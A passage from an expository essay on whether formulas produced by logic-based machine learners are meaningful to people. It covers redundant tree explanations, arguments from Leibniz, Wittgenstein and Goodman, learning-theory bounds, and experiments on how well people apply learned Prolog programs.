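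Even with that help, ID3 left out a question that the experts had supplied and thought belonged in the tree: whether White is in checkmate. It did so because other questions already gave the right answer for those positions. Shapiro wanted the tree to be right for the right reasons, and proposed letting experts require that certain questions appear, or appear in a certain order. This is the same reply as before, that people can change how a learner chooses.

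People can also change the form of the output. In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, Gaines (1995) returned to the ending with the pawn and rook using Induct, a learner that states a default answer, then exceptions to it, then exceptions to those. Although experts hadn't broken the problem down for it, Induct produced a graph about as simple as one based on Shapiro's structured solution, and much of the top level was the same. This counts against the idea that only people can organise the problem. But Induct used attributes that Shapiro's experts had helped to define, and some of its rules for rare positions were little like the experts' rules.

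The chess work provides little evidence about readers. Michie reports one master's reaction to Quinlan's tree, and Shapiro and Gaines relied on their own judgement when comparing how understandable the solutions were. The problem is also not limited to learned rules. Shapiro describes a correct 1977 program for king and pawn against king, made up of 48 rules, that people found just as opaque.

A well-known counterexample dates from the 1970s, when Michalski and colleagues had a general learning program derive rules for diagnosing soybean diseases from 307 cases. By Michie's account, the rules misdiagnosed only one of 376 new plants. Rules that the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen had written with the researchers were right in 83% of cases, and hard work raised that to 93%. Jacobsen then adopted the program's rules as reference material in place of the handwritten ones. Gaines notes, however,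 that few others have repeated this success.

### Conditions that do no work

Some conditions are unnecessary as well as odd, because removing them would not change any predictions. Shapiro introduces ID3 with a tree about whether to use an umbrella. If the weather is dry or blustery, the answer is no. If it is wet, the tree tests whether you are sheltered and, if you aren't, whether you are already soaked. The answer is yes if you are neither and no otherwise.

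The tree outputs "no" for someone who is soaked, in wet weather and without shelter. The explanation read off the tree lists all three conditions. But the tree outputs "no" for everyone who is soaked, whatever the weather and whether or not they have shelter, so the other two conditions are redundant.

Longer trees can produce much more redundant explanations. A tree might have ten yes-or-no questions in a row, where "no" to any of them ends the process with the same answer. A case that gets its first "no" at the tenth question has an explanation with ten conditions, nine of them unnecessary. A tree can have any number of questions, so the redundancy has no limit. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, surveys results of this kind and concludes that explanations from supposedly interpretable models, including decision trees, rule lists and rule sets, can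 be "arbitrarily redundant".

A coherent tree can still be redundant. In Shapiro's top-level chess tree, a position that White fails to win only because of a delayed skewer passes through all five questions. Two of the answers are enough to classify it, since White can't safely capture the rook and Black threatens the skewer.

A computer can remove the redundant conditions from the explanation for one case by testing each condition in turn. If the remaining conditions still rule out every path to a different answer, it drops that condition for good. For the soaked person, it can drop the wet weather and the lack of shelter, because nobody who is soaked ever reaches the answer yes. It has to keep the condition about being soaked, because without it the answer could be yes. Marques-Silva reports that computing one such explanation is tractable for decision trees, meaning that the time does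 not grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

This addresses redundancy but not incoherence, because the procedure would keep the condition about airlines wherever a prediction depends on it.

### Which steps need evidence from people

Whether learners choose by fit and length is a question about programs, and researchers can answer it by reading the code.

A computer can help measure how common incoherent formulas are by generating many formulas that fit the same data, as ID3 did for Shapiro. But somebody has to judge which of them are coherent. If Murphy and Medin are right that coherence depends on what the reader knows, the people who will use the formulas should make that judgement.

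The ratings for calling codes are consistent with the psychological claim that people understand a formula by relating its parts to what they know, since the prediction became plausible once the hypothesis named a group of countries that readers knew something about. A more direct test would be to tell some readers which countries have codes above 221 and see whether they rate the original rule more highly than other readers do.

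The final conclusion, that people cannot make sense of the output, needs the most evidence. Shapiro wanted rules to be "brain-compatible", meaning that a person could both understand them and check them mentally against any given case. Quinlan's tree probably fails on both counts, because few people could keep track of 84 tests in their heads. The rule about bands and airlines is easy to check, so it could fail only if people cannot understand it.

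An experiment to test whether incoherent rules are harder to use or only less convincing would need pairs of rules that are equally long and accurate and differ only in whether their conditions belong together. Participants would apply the rules to new cases and rate how convincing they are. Crowdsourced ratings and studies with medical experts can show which rules people prefer, but not how many mistakes people make when using them. If people made no more mistakes with the incoherent rules, those rules would be poor explanations only in the sense that people find them unconvincing.

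## The case that being expressible in logic shows nothing

The opposing argument, which we can call the argument from generality, runs as follows:

1. For any finite set of examples, some formula fits, whether or not the examples have anything meaningful in common.
2. If something would be true either way, it is no evidence for one possibility over the other.
3. So the existence of a fitting formula is no evidence that the examples have anything meaningful in common, or that the formula would make sense to a reader.

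Bayes' rule makes the second premise exact. Write $C$ for the hypothesis that the examples have something meaningful in common, and $F$ for the fact that some formula fits them. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid F)}{P(\neg C \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid C)}{P(F \mid \neg C)} \cdot \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}.$$

If a fitting formula always exists, then $P(F \mid C)$ and $P(F \mid \neg C)$ are both 1, so learning $F$ doesn't change the odds of $C$.

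Both sides of the dispute can misread a formula. Even random noise has a formula that fits it, so some enthusiasts are wrong to infer that a learner has explained a phenomenon because it has found a formula for it. Logic can also express coherent formulas, so an incoherent one reflects how the learner chose, and critics who blame logic are mistaken. For instance, a learner that prefers a rule about theatres and airlines to one about theatres and concert halls could have expressed either rule in the same language.

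### Who holds the premises

No single text seems to set out the whole argument, but the idea behind it is old. In *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined someone scattering points on a page at random. He held that some formula generates a line through all the points in the order they were drawn, and that the outline of any face also has a formula. He concluded that any world God could have made would follow some rule. Leibniz thought that we see something as irregular when its rule is very complex, and that God chose the world with the simplest rules and the richest variety of phenomena. On this view, because every possible world follows some rule, only the simplicity of the rule distinguishes one world from another.

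The argument against enthusiasts for logic appears almost in full in a 1983 dispute. Nils Nilsson, then president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, had proposed that AI should be the study of representing knowledge in logic-like languages and reasoning with it by rules of inference. Pentland and Fischler, in *A More Rational View of Logic*, agreed that logic can state anything that somebody has specified accurately. But Turing machines (simple abstract computers) and Bayesian decision theory are also universal, and each formalism can describe the others. Pentland and Fischler therefore distinguished what a language can describe from what it is useful or appropriate for describing. Quantum mechanics could in principle describe a human population, but nobody uses it that way because the description would be too complex to use and would not mention people.

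In the mid-1980s, Robert Kowalski, a pioneer of logic programming, supplied the main premise for defending logic against its critics when he described it as "strong on formalism but weak on concepts". Logically valid sentences are true under every interpretation, so they contain no information about the actual world. People have to supply the concepts, and Kowalski thought they could separate those concepts from any particular formalism, much as they can separate software from the hardware it runs on. The success of logic-based planning programs had depended more on how well they modelled the world than on their use of logic. If Kowalski was right, critics are wrong to blame logic for a badly chosen concept.

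More recently, Belle, in *On the relevance of logic for AI*, defended logic against critics who think of it as a language for discrete statements that are either true or false. Fuzzy logics allow degrees of truth, so if A is true to degree 0.6 and B to degree 0.4, "A and B" is true to degree 0.4. Other logics express constraints on real numbers. In the language ProbLog, a program can give two coins probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 of landing heads, which implies that both land heads with probability 0.3. Modal logics express beliefs and possibilities, and non-monotonic logics express rules with exceptions.

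Belle presents this flexibility as a strength, and it is one for anyone choosing a language. But each extension also lets formulas express more phenomena, so the existence of a formula shows even less, though Belle does not draw that conclusion.

*Explainability via Short Formulas* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2022) defines a logic very broadly, as a set of models (the things that formulas describe), a set of formulas, a function that gives each formula a value in each model, and a measure of each formula's complexity. This definition covers Turing machines and neural networks. For example, if the models are photographs and the formulas are networks that classify them, a network's value is its answer for a given photograph. Anyone who thinks a formula is meaningful simply because it belongs to a logic would have to accept that a large table of a network's weights is meaningful too.

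Jaakkola and colleagues avoid this consequence because they define explanation by size. To explain why a formula has a certain value in one model, they look for the smallest formula that has the same value in that model and has that value only in models where the original does too. Their example is the polynomial $x^5 - 2x^4 - x^3 - 5x^2 - 2x - 3$, which is positive when $x = 4$. The explanation is $x - 3$, because it is also positive when $x = 4$ and the polynomial is positive whenever $x - 3$ is.

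A formula can be useless if there is no limit on its size. *Learning and logic*, a page on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI, gives human preferences as an example. Logic is so expressive that, with enough work, we might define a reasonable proxy for what people want, but the definition would be "hopelessly complex". Belle also accepts that logic has practical limits. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) recommends combining logic with neural networks, partly because purely logical methods cope badly with large amounts of image and sound data.

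### A formula for every set of labels

The first premise has a short proof. Suppose that each case has a number of yes-or-no features, and that somebody has labelled the cases positive or negative. The labelling is consistent if no two cases with the same features have different labels. For each positive case, write a conjunction that lists the value of every feature, and then join these conjunctions with "or". With three features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and two positive cases, the result might be

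$$(a \land b \land \neg c) \lor (\neg a \land \neg b \land c).$$

A case satisfies one of the conjunctions only if it has exactly the features listed there. So the formula is just a list of the positive examples, true of every positive case and false of every negative one, whatever the labels are.

If 100 cities are described by ten such features and no two cities are alike, there are $2^{100}$ ways to label them, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and each labelling has a formula. If we toss a coin for each city and label the city "high quality of life" when the coin lands heads, a formula will fit the result perfectly. It will have about 50 conjunctions of ten conditions each, though a good learner could shorten it. Because every labelling has a formula, finding one doesn't rule out any labelling.

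A learner that may use only one conjunction can fit far fewer labellings. Each of the ten features can be required, forbidden or left out, which gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ conjunctions. Adding the formula that is always false brings the total to 59,050. These formulas can fit at most 59,050 of the $2^{100}$ labellings, or about 5 in $10^{26}$. If the labels came from coin tosses, almost certainly no conjunction would fit them, so finding one that does is very strong evidence that the labels depend on the features.

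Between these extremes, the evidence weakens as the formula grows. Formulas with up to six conjunctions can express at most $59{,}050^6$ functions, enough to fit about 3% of the labellings. A perfect fit with six conjunctions is therefore still some evidence that the labels were not coin tosses. As the learner is allowed more conjunctions, the share of labellings it can fit rises to 100%.

### A sentence for every finite structure

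The proof so far covers lists of features, but many logic-based learners work with relations such as `parent`. A similar result holds for first-order logic, which adds "for every" and "there is". A first-order sentence can completely describe any finite structure (a set of things and the relations among them), except for the names of the things.

The family in the grandparent example shows how. It has nine people, so there are 81 ordered pairs (counting each person paired with themselves), and in nine of these the first person is a parent of the second. The sentence begins "there are nine things" and then lists 118 conditions. Thirty-six make the nine things different from one another, one rules out anything else, and the other 81 specify for each pair whether `parent` holds. Any structure that satisfies this sentence is isomorphic to the family, meaning that it has the same family tree apart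 from the names.

We could just as well draw arrows at random among nine points. There are $2^{81}$ ways to do so, about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$, and each has a sentence with 118 conditions. In most of these drawings, the arrows could not represent parenthood because some point would be its own ancestor. The existence of the sentence and its number of conditions therefore do not distinguish drawings that could represent a family from those that could not.

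Zhang, Jiang and Quan (2024), in *A Theory of Formalisms for Representing Knowledge*, use the same method for whole knowledge bases. They treat a knowledge base as a set of pairs, each made up of a database and a statement that follows from it given the knowledge base. They put any knowledge base into logic by writing one rule for each pair, whose conditions describe the database and whose conclusion is the statement. They call a formalism universal if it can represent whatever any other formalism can, and they prove that a computer can translate between any two universal formalisms, one to one and in both directions. They offer this result as a partial answer to the long dispute over whether AI should represent knowledge explicitly, as in logic, or implicitly, as in neural networks.

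### Short in which vocabulary?

How short a learned formula is depends on the vocabulary it is written in, so a short formula is not necessarily special. Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate this with parity, which is whether an even number of five yes-or-no variables are true.

| What the language offers | Shortest description | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the five variables, in flat rules | 16 rules | 80 |
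| Three auxiliary predicates as well | 8 rules | 16 |
| "Exclusive or" as a basic connective | 1 expression | 5 variables, each used once |

Five variables have 32 combinations of values, and 16 of these have an even number of true values. Changing any one variable switches that number between even and odd, so a rule that left out a variable would cover both an even case and an odd one. Each rule must therefore mention all five variables and cover just one combination.

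The auxiliary predicates save space by building up the answer in stages. The predicate `parity45` covers the last two variables and takes two rules, one for when both are true and one for when neither is. Two more rules combine it with the third variable to define `parity345`, and so on. For 20 variables, the flat description needs 524,288 rules and the structured one only 38. "Exclusive or" is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Chained through all the variables, it is true when an odd number of them are true, so negating the chain expresses parity.

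In a language that allows definitions, people can make up for a missing word. They can define "exclusive or" once, in two rules, and then reuse it. Two extra rules hardly matter in a very large problem, but they make a considerable difference in the formulas researchers want people to read, which have perhaps five or ten conditions.

Logic can also be a clumsy way to store information that has a simple form in another representation. Arbital's example is a set of items in order, which is easier to store as a list than as every fact about which item comes before which. For 20 items, the list has 20 entries, but there are 190 such facts.

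The choice of vocabulary affects predictions as well as the length of formulas. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if people examine it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, even though the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

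Goodman argued that "green" isn't simpler than "grue" just because the definition of "grue" mentions a date, since which word needs a date depends on the words a person starts with. He added the word "bleen", for blue things that people examine before the date and green things that they don't. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

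A learner whose background knowledge contained `grue` but not `green` could return the rule `grue(A) :- emerald(A)`. The rule fits every emerald observed so far and has only one condition, so the learner would not penalize it for poor fit or length. Goodman thought we should prefer "green" because people have long used it in successful predictions. Pentland and Fischler remark that laws, which must hold in hypothetical cases as well as actual ones, need to be described in terms of a subject's natural kinds. Logic does not determine which kinds are natural, so people have to decide that when they choose the predicates.

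### When a formula does carry information

Ludwig Wittgenstein gives both the argument from generality and a reply to it in *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). His example is a white surface with irregular black spots. If we lay a net of squares over the surface and record whether each square is black or white, we can describe any such pattern as closely as we like by making the mesh fine enough. We therefore learn nothing about the pattern from the fact that some net can describe it, but we do learn something if a net of one particular fineness describes it completely. A ten-by-ten net, for instance, can produce $2^{100}$ patterns, but irregular spots would hardly ever match one of them exactly.

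Learning theory turns this reply into a calculation. Suppose that somebody lists $N$ formulas before seeing any data, and that the learner may return only a formula from the list. Take a formula that is wrong about more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all cases. The chance that it nevertheless fits $m$ randomly drawn cases is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are at most $N$ such formulas, so the chance that any of them fits is less than $N(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $N e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If we set this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, we get

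$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every formula on the list that fits the whole sample is wrong in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases in general. For the 59,050 single conjunctions, with a sample of 100 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.14, so a conjunction that fits the sample is probably right at least 86% of the time. If the learner may use any formula, it can choose from $2^{1024}$ functions of ten features, and $\varepsilon$ rises to 7.1. That bound is useless because no formula can be wrong more than 100% of the time.

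Anselm Blumer and colleagues made a version of this bound famous in their 1987 paper "Occam's Razor". They wrote each hypothesis as a string of bits. At most about $2^n$ hypotheses have codes of length $n$, so limiting the length also limits the number of hypotheses. But *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) objects that this is not really about Occam's razor, because the guarantee comes from the size of the class. A list of 59,050 long, bizarre formulas would give the same bound of 14% if somebody had written it down in advance.

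Suppose a researcher looks at the data, then invents a predicate `special` that is true of exactly the positive cases and proposes the rule `positive(A) :- special(A)`. The rule has only one condition and fits perfectly, but the researcher could have written such a rule for any data. For the same reason, a learner that invents predicates has to count their definitions towards the length of its formula.

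Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, also applies simplicity to classes of hypotheses instead of single ones. A class "shatters" a set of cases if it contains a hypothesis for every possible labelling of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. The class of all formulas over ten features shatters the set of all 1,024 possible cases. Single conjunctions can shatter some sets of ten cases but no set of eleven. A smaller VC dimension gives a better guarantee that the learner will probably find a hypothesis nearly as good as any in the class, but that is little help if they are all bad. Sterkenburg concludes that people should choose a simple class, but only as simple as their prior knowledge allows.

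In a sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2026) defends giving up some fit for the sake of simplicity. For a class $\mathcal{H}$ with a finite VC dimension and a sample of size $m$, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ that, for every hypothesis $h$ in the class,

$$\text{error of } h \text{ on new cases} \;\le\; \text{error of } h \text{ on the sample} + \varepsilon_{\mathcal{H}}(m,\delta).$$

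The last term is larger for richer classes. A learner choosing among several classes can minimise the sum, which may mean accepting a few mistakes on the sample to stay within a simpler class. Sterkenburg argues that people who want these guarantees have to prefer simplicity to some extent, and this justification does not assume that the truth is simple.

None of this solves Goodman's problem, because the bounds hold only if new cases come from the same source as the sample. A sample of emeralds examined before the date contains none examined after it. If we assume that the later emeralds are relevantly similar to the earlier ones, we have already assumed that "green" is the right word.

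Restricting the logic can also make expressibility informative. No first-order formula defines "ancestor" from `parent` for families of every size, but Prolog can define it with a rule that refers to itself. So if a relation has a first-order definition that works for every family, it is not the ancestor relation. Belle describes research that uses logic in this way to study graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them. These networks correspond to fairly limited fragments of first-order logic, so researchers expect them to fail on questions that those fragments can't express.

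### Regularity without meaning

A short formula that fits the data, in a language fixed beforehand, is good evidence of a regularity, but a regularity doesn't have to be meaningful. Suppose the only conjunction that fit 100 randomly chosen cities was about bands and airlines. The 14% bound would apply to it just as it would to a rule about theatres and concert halls. These bounds can support the claim that a learned rule will predict well, but not that people will see why its conditions belong together.

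Someone who fully understands a formula's structure may still not know what the formula is about. Pentland and Fischler describe a thought experiment in which a knowledge base about first-year calculus happens to be identical to one about the Battle of Waterloo. Only the user's intentions determine which subject it describes. Learned formulas usually avoid this problem only because people have supplied words such as `parent`.

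The defence of logic also has limits. If users restrict a learner to flat rules, it needs 16 of them to express parity, and critics can fairly blame its language for that. Kowalski thought knowledge more important than formalism, but he also warned that a poor formalism can interfere with representing knowledge. Critics who say that general learners produce incoherent formulas don't need to blame logic at all, because they object to how such learners choose formulas.

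Zhang and colleagues count two knowledge bases as the same if they give the same answers, reasoning that users care about outputs and not about what goes on inside. By this standard, the 16 flat rules for parity are the same as the 8 structured ones, though they differ for someone who has to read them. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that the structured rules are much easier to comprehend, but theorems about what logic can express can't confirm or refute this, because it is a claim about readers.

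## Whether people can apply learned logic programs

Experimenters can compare how easily people understand two sets of rules by testing readers on both. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues did this in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, using a test modelled on school reading comprehension exercises. Participants read a logic program instead of a passage, then answered questions about it.

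### Family relations under anonymous names

The programs define four family relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Participants saw a family tree, the facts about who is whose father or mother, and a program for a predicate that the researchers called only `p`. One version of the grandparent program works like the earlier one with `new1`. With the variables renamed, it is:

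```
p(A,B) :- p1(A,C), p1(C,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

Here the invented predicate `p1` means "parent". One question was "What is the result of p(john,X)?", and the choices were false, Sam, Jo, both Sam and Jo, and "don't know". A participant has to find John's children, Harry and Susan, and then their children. Harry's children are Sam and Jo, and Susan has none, so the answer is both Sam and Jo. Each program came with two questions like this and five true-or-false questions, such as whether `p(bill,bob)` holds.

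Schmid and colleagues varied three things. Some participants saw the names `father` and `mother`, while others saw `q1` and `q2`, with two-letter codes in place of people's names. Everyone saw two programs with the invented predicate `p` and two without it. Some had to give `p` a meaningful name before answering the questions, and others did so afterwards.

The researchers first tried the material on 16 computer science students at Imperial College London who knew Prolog well. Thirteen answered every question correctly, and anonymous names made no difference to them. The main experiment, in April 2016, used cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken at least one semester of Prolog. Of the 87 who began, three did not finish, and the researchers excluded six who had answered "don't know" to more than half the questions. The remaining 78 probably understood the programs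 somewhat better than the whole class.

Students who saw the meaningful names `father` and `mother` scored higher on all four programs, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather, with an estimated advantage of 1.55 questions out of seven (p = 0.03). For great-grandparent, the estimate was 1.12 (p = 0.069).

The invented predicate, `p1`, did not help in general. It should have helped most with great-grandparent, which takes eight rules without `p1` and three with it. Even there, Schmid and colleagues found an advantage only among students who saw anonymous names and answered the questions before naming the predicate, and this advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The experiment gives only weak support to the view that structured rules are easier to understand than flat ones.

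The students' scores differed much more according to whether they could name the relation:

| Program | Students who named it correctly | Their average (of 7) | Students who named it incorrectly | Their average (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

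The few students who gave no name did worst on every program. All four differences between students who named the relation correctly and those who named it incorrectly are significant (p < 0.001), but they don't show that recognising a relation makes its program easier to apply. If it did, students who had to think of a name before applying the program should have done better, and in general they didn't. Perhaps students who are good at Prolog are good at both naming relations and applying programs.

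The number of rules was a poor guide to difficulty. On average, the 78 students scored highest on great-grandparent (6.2), although it has the longest program. They scored lowest on ancestor (4.2), whose program has only four rules but refers to itself. However, everyone worked through the programs in the same order, with ancestor last, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the difference.

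### A rule that students could apply but not find

Most people already know what a grandparent is, so the family programs can't show that a learner has taught anyone anything. In 2018 Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, reported a second experiment, in which they disguised the grandparent relation as chemistry. Participants read that they worked in a laboratory and had observed two reactions, `q1` and `q2`, among substances with names such as `aa` and `ab`. They had 21 facts about which substance turns into which, and ten test results, half of them positive, about which pairs of substances were linked by an "exothermic" (heat-releasing) chain of reactions. Metagol returned four rules for these data, one for each order in which two reactions can follow each other: `q1` then `q1`, `q1` then `q2`, `q2` then `q2`, and `q2` then `q1`. With its variables renamed,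 the last rule is:

```
exothermic(A,B) :- q2(A,C), q1(C,B).
```

Together, the rules make a pair exothermic if two reactions of either kind lead from the first substance to the second.

The participants were 43 Osnabrück undergraduates with a good background in Prolog and logic. Twenty-two of them, chosen at random, first saw only the facts and test results, tried to write the rules themselves, and took a seven-question test like the one in the family experiment. They then saw Metagol's rules and took a second, equivalent test. The other 21 did an unrelated task, then saw the rules and took the test once.

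Only one of the 22 found the correct rules. Thirteen had tried, and most of their rules covered too little or too much. One student wrote only the last of the four rules above, which accounts for two of the five positive results. Muggleton and colleagues left out the student who had succeeded, who got full marks on both tests, and compared the rest:

| Group | What they had seen | Average score (of 7) | Accuracy |
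|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rules (21) | Examples only | 1.76 | 0.25 |
| The same students | Examples, then Metagol's rules | 5.24 | 0.75 |
| Saw the rules straight away (21) | Metagol's rules | 4.33 | 0.62 |

The first group improved significantly (p < 0.001), and the two groups' scores after seeing the rules did not differ significantly (p = 0.119). Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires a system to teach people something that improves their performance.

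The first group's accuracy rose by 0.50, but this may overstate the effect of the rules because these students had already practised on an equivalent test. Accuracy was 0.37 higher among students who saw the rules straight away than among those who had seen only examples. This difference may also overstate the effect. Someone who guessed at every question would get about three out of seven right, but the students who had seen only examples averaged 1.76, so they must often have chosen "don't know" or followed a mistaken rule. The students who saw the rules straight away got about 1.3 more questions right than they would have by guessing.

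Metagol's rules also make no sense as chemistry. They imply that the chain from `ae` through `aj` to `ap` releases heat although neither of its steps does, whereas a real chain of reactions releases the total heat of its steps. Presumably the students treated the task as an abstract puzzle. They still applied the rules and did better than students who had only the examples, which is evidence against the claim that people can't use a formula unless it fits what they know.

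### A game strategy that helped and harmed

Ai and colleagues next asked whether learned rules could make people perform worse. Their learner, MIPlain, works out how to win at noughts and crosses. Its background knowledge includes which moves are legal, what counts as a win, and a predicate for counting pairs, where a pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. For positions that X can win in two moves, it learned two rules. With more descriptive names for the variables, they are:

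```
win_2(Now,Next) :- move(Now,Next), win_2_1(Next).
win_2_1(Next) :- number_of_pairs(Next,x,2), number_of_pairs(Next,o,0).
```

X should make a move that leaves X with two pairs and O with none. O can block only one pair, and X completes the other.

The strategy for winning in three moves builds on this one. X makes a move that creates exactly one pair, which O has to block. After the block, X must have no pairs left but be able to win in two moves. The strategy takes seven rules, including the two above. To win in one move, X completes a line.

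Ai and colleagues translated these rules into short comments and pictures, with manual adjustments, and showed participants those instead of the rules. Participants might read that a move was good because it gave the player two pairs and left the opponent none, or bad because it did not create enough pairs.

In three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, the researchers found no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, and the researchers thought the German middle-school pupils in one trial had too much to take in. They therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses, but the new layout hides this.

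Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants first chose moves in 15 positions, five for each length of win. They then trained on nine more positions, choosing between two moves and learning which was right. Half of the participants also saw the explanations. A final test used rotated and flipped versions of the first 15 positions. The researchers analysed the 58 participants with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group.

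The effect of the explanations depended on how many moves the win took. For wins in two moves, people who had seen explanations did better on the final test than people who hadn't (p = 0.028). For wins in three moves, the two groups began at the same level, but the performance of those who saw explanations fell (p = 0.005). For wins in one move, the explanations brought no improvement. A parallel trial with students at the University of Bamberg was too small to be conclusive, since it left only seven people who had seen explanations and two who hadn't.

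### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues account for these results with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation can help only if the learned program stays within bounds on its size and on the effort of applying it.

The size bound assumes that people learn a strategy by searching through possible programs, and that they can search only so many. Suppose there are $m$ templates for a rule, each with one predicate in its conclusion and at most $j$ in its conditions, and $p$ predicates to fill them with. There are then at most $m\,p^{1+j}$ ways to write one rule. If everyone in a group can comprehend at most $n$ rules, the largest space they can search has size

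$$B = \left(m\,p^{1+j}\right)^n = m^n p^{(1+j)n}.$$

MIPlain has four templates with at most two conditions each, and Ai and colleagues count two predicates, one for moves and one for pairs. That makes $4 \times 2^3 = 32$ ways to write a rule. Ai and colleagues estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that $n$ was two for the crowdsourced group and four for the students. The bounds are $32^2 = 1{,}024$ programs for the crowdsourced group and $32^4 = 1{,}048{,}576$ for the students. The two rules for winning in two moves are just within the smaller bound. The seven rules for winning in three moves belong to a space of $32^7$ programs, about 34 billion, far above both bounds. When a program exceeds the bound, people learn only part of it, and the theory predicts that the explanation will harm their performance.

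The other bound concerns the symbols that a person has to keep in mind while applying a program. A board costs 10, one for the predicate that represents it and one for each square. Finding a legal move then costs 34:

- 12 for the question, which consists of `move`, the board and an unknown result;
- 21 for the answer, in which a second board replaces the unknown;
- 1 for the outcome "true".

The mental effort of applying the whole program is the sum of the effort each step takes. Ai and colleagues compare this with the effort of solving the same problem with as few background predicates as possible. In this game, that means using only legal moves and wins, as an earlier learner called MIGO did. Without a way to count pairs, a player has to look ahead at the opponent's replies. If the explained program takes at least as much effort to apply as MIGO's, the theory predicts no benefit.

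| Position | Within the size bound? | Cheaper than MIGO's program? | Effect in the crowdsourced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Yes | No | No improvement |
| Win in two moves | Yes | Yes | Better |
| Win in three moves | No | Yes | Worse |

The bound fits the results well, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Ai and colleagues estimated $n$ from descriptions of the three-move strategy given by people in the same experiment, so the harm from that strategy is hardly an independent test of the bound. A better test would be to fix $n$ in advance and predict the results for a different game. It's also unclear why someone who is given a rule should have to search for it. The Osnabrück students did well on great-grandparent, whose program had eight rules half the time, but they saw the program again when the questions began, while the game players had to remember what they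 had learned.

The harmful strategy was coherent. A player can see why each condition is there, since a single pair forces the opponent to block, and the block leads to a position that the player can win in two moves. The chemistry rules contradicted what people know about heat, but they helped. The studies differed in many ways, but together they suggest that whether people can use a formula depends more on how much they have to remember and work out than on whether its conditions are coherent.

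### Teaching a sorting method in stages

If people can take in only a few rules at a time, teaching them a long program in parts may help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, a method for putting a list in order. Merge sort treats each item as a sorted list of length one, then merges pairs of sorted lists until one list remains. To merge two lists, it compares their first items and moves the smaller one to the output, repeating this until one list is empty. It then adds the rest of the other list.

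A version of Metagol learned a three-rule program for merging. With those rules available, it needed three more for sorting, compared with five when it learned sorting from scratch. Ai and colleagues predicted that people would also benefit from learning merging first. They estimated the difficulty of finding a program with $n$ rules and $p$ predicates as roughly $n \ln p$. For sorting, this gives $3 \ln 8 = 6.2$ for someone who has already learned merging and $5 \ln 6 = 9.0$ for someone who hasn't.

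Participants sorted pictures of fruit by weight. They couldn't see the weights and had to compare the fruits two at a time on a balance. Some learned merging before sorting, and others learned sorting first. Within each order, some saw explanations of merging, again in words and pictures based on the learned rules, and others saw only whether their answers were right. Nobody saw explanations of sorting. Ai and colleagues recruited 124 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed results from the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were within one standard deviation of the average, about 20 in each of the four groups. They based the score for each answer on the correlation between the participant's order and the correct one.

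People who learned merging first sorted significantly better (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). But everyone took the sorting test at the end, so those who learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had worked on merging in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out such effects.

The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting. Ai and colleagues count the merging result as support for the cognitive window, because the learned merging program already used as few background predicates as possible and so could not take less mental effort than the basic solution. The theory does predict this result, but an experiment with 20 people per group could also easily miss a modest benefit.

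They also matched the order of each person's comparisons against 24 sorting algorithms to see how people sorted. Among those who learned merging first with explanations, the number who used something like quicksort at least once rose from 7 of 20 in training to 13 in the test (p = 0.031). Quicksort picks one item and divides the rest into lighter and heavier ones. This group's quicksort-like answers scored higher than their other answers, at 0.83 against 0.73 (p = 0.043). Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the number who used merge sort rose from 2 of 20 to 9 (p = 0.016).

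Ai and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations helped people to adopt efficient strategies. However, they highlighted whichever algorithm had increased most in each group, which makes small p-values easier to obtain. Also, the people who saw merging explained moved towards quicksort, while those who had to work merging out for themselves moved towards merge sort. This is odd, because one would expect the opposite if the explanations had conveyed the learned program.

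### Concepts and words that people supplied

These experiments show that people can use some learned formulas, including one that almost none of them could find alone. This refutes the blanket claim that the output of logic-based learners is meaningless to people. But it doesn't show that such output is inherently readable, since the same learner produced one strategy that helped people and another that harmed their performance.

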